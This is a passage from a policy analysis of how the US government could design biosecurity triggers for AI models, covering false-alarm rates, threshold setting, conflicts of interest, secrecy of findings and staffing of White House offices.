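| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and benchtop machines |

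Panjabi is looking for signs that people can use knowledge from AI in a real laboratory, so he deliberately excludes a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question.

The first two actions mainly help detect the trigger. A novice's success may go unnoticed without independent testing, and a DNA supplier may not know that AI designed a sequence unless it carries a watermark. The government would therefore need both measures in place beforehand, and it would still have to decide what to do once the trigger occurs, such as set a 60-day deadline for a new filter.

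#### False alarms

Suppose, with invented figures, that the government tests 20 models a year and one of them crosses the threshold. The test flags a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. In an average year, it will flag 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about two in three alarms will be false.

Testing every flagged model a second time, with the same accuracy, would leave an average of 0.81 dangerous models and 0.19 safe ones flagged, so about four in five flagged models would be dangerous. But the chance of missing the dangerous model would rise from 10 to 19 percent. The calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which they won't if they use similar questions.

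The government can require one test for some responses and two for others. After one test, about a third of alarms are real, so an action is worth taking if it would prevent harm worth at least three times its cost when the alarm is real. A temporary stricter filter might well meet that standard. For a large vaccine purchase, officials could wait for the second test, after which the harm prevented would need to be only about a quarter greater than the cost.

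#### Thresholds that nothing crosses

A department that would have to pay for the response has a reason to choose a threshold that no model will reach, and vague wording can make that easier. In Panjabi's third trigger, "substantially" could mean that AI saves a beginner a tenth of the usual practice or nine-tenths of it. Officials could also insist on proof from a laboratory trial, which could take months, and the 60 days would begin only after the trial ended. Or they could rewrite the threshold later, as Anthropic has done with its own.

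A department that would have to pay for the response to a finding could avoid the expense by setting the threshold for a finding too high, or by raising it after seeing the test results. Congress could make this harder by having model testers and pathogen specialists set the threshold without that department. They would record it before testing the model, and any later change would apply only to future tests. But they might set the threshold too low because they would not bear the cost, so a senior official should be able to reject a finding.

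The law could require that official to give written reasons within a fixed time, and put the finding into effect if the official doesn't respond. The drug policy office's 30-day limit on requests to move money works similarly. Under such a rule, an official who wanted to avoid acting on a finding would at least have to do so on the record, under their own name.

### Whether any of this could pass

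In *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, Mauroni likes many of the CSIS recommendations but does not believe they have "a chance in hell" of adoption. Friedrichs himself notes that every administration since 1996 has published a strategy or plan against biological threats, but none has fully carried one out, and Congress has never fully funded one. The President's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut biodefense spending by about $3.4 billion, or 11 percent.

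Mandatory testing would be even harder. President Trump's June order kept its model reviews voluntary, and the White House accord with technology companies leaves the companies largely responsible for deciding when a risk is serious enough to act on.

Small parts of these plans are more likely to be adopted than whole plans. NSCEB (2026) reports that 26 provisions at least partly reflecting its recommendations had become law by August 2026. The commission made this count itself, and some of the provisions may reflect only a small part of a recommendation. But the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) also says that Congress and the White House took up many of that commission's earlier proposals.

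The proposal for a biotechnology office has not yet become law. However, the House Appropriations Committee has directed OMB to report how much the government spends on biotechnology across agencies, and where regulations overlap or leave gaps. That report could give Congress some of the information the office would have collected, even if the office is never created. The commission's legal authority ends on 31 December 2026 (NSCEB, 2026), so legislators will soon have to continue without its help.

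### Promoting biotechnology while judging its risks

Under Bice's amendment, one office would help companies bring biotechnology products to market, ease regulation of well-understood products and coordinate the response to biosecurity threats. Its director would therefore have a reason to hope a worrying finding was wrong. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict because it both promotes American industry and runs CAISI.

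The United States has already had trouble with one agency both promoting and regulating a technology. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it was too close to the industry.

The director of a combined office would see new companies and products every year, while a biological disaster might never happen during their term. Supporters of a combined office can reply that people who work with a technology every day understand its risks best, and that a disaster would badly damage the industry the office wants to promote. It would still be safer for model testers and intelligence analysts to write the finding and for the biotechnology office to add its view of the costs. GAO could check whether the finding changed after the office saw a draft.

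### Keeping a finding secret

Announcing the finding on 1 March would tell attackers which chatbot to use for the next 60 days. But if the government never announced it, outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the filter or officials had ignored the problem. Putting the office inside the NSC would make it even harder for outsiders to find out, because NSC staff rarely testify before Congress.

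The government could follow the practice of software companies, which fix a flaw before describing it. It could immediately give the full finding to the relevant committees of Congress in a classified session. After the deadline, it could publish the dates of the finding and of each reply, and whether the new filter passed its test. Britain's progress reports on its biological strategy show that a government can publish useful information while keeping sensitive work secret.

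The people who must fix the problem also need to see enough of the evidence. The developer's engineers cannot block a method they are not allowed to know about, so the company would need some staff with security clearances. Any licensed auditor who had to check the new filter against a classified test would also need a clearance.

### What happens under a new president

The White House pandemic office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and none from mid-2025, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. In July 2026 it had one, and a second specialist worked at the National Security Council. A former official told NOTUS that one person could not run the office alone.

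The CSIS plan would put its new office inside the NSC, which had its own vacancies. Gerald Parker's resignation as head of the NSC's biosecurity directorate in July 2025 left both that directorate and the pandemic office empty, Think Global Health reported. In the 60-day case, there might have been nobody to receive the finding. Another former official blamed staff turnover at the NSC and the White House science office for the long delay in the administration's rules on high-risk research.

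Creating an office by law does not guarantee that it will be staffed, as happened with the pandemic office. The Bipartisan Commission's choice of the Vice President reduces this risk because the vice presidency is rarely vacant, but a new president could give the Vice President other priorities.

Career staff at CAISI or the national laboratories are less likely to leave when a president does, although a new administration can cut their budgets. Congress could also require the department heads themselves to reply. If the White House office were empty on 1 March, the Commerce Secretary would still have to answer in writing by the deadline. Congress could then see which department heads had not replied.
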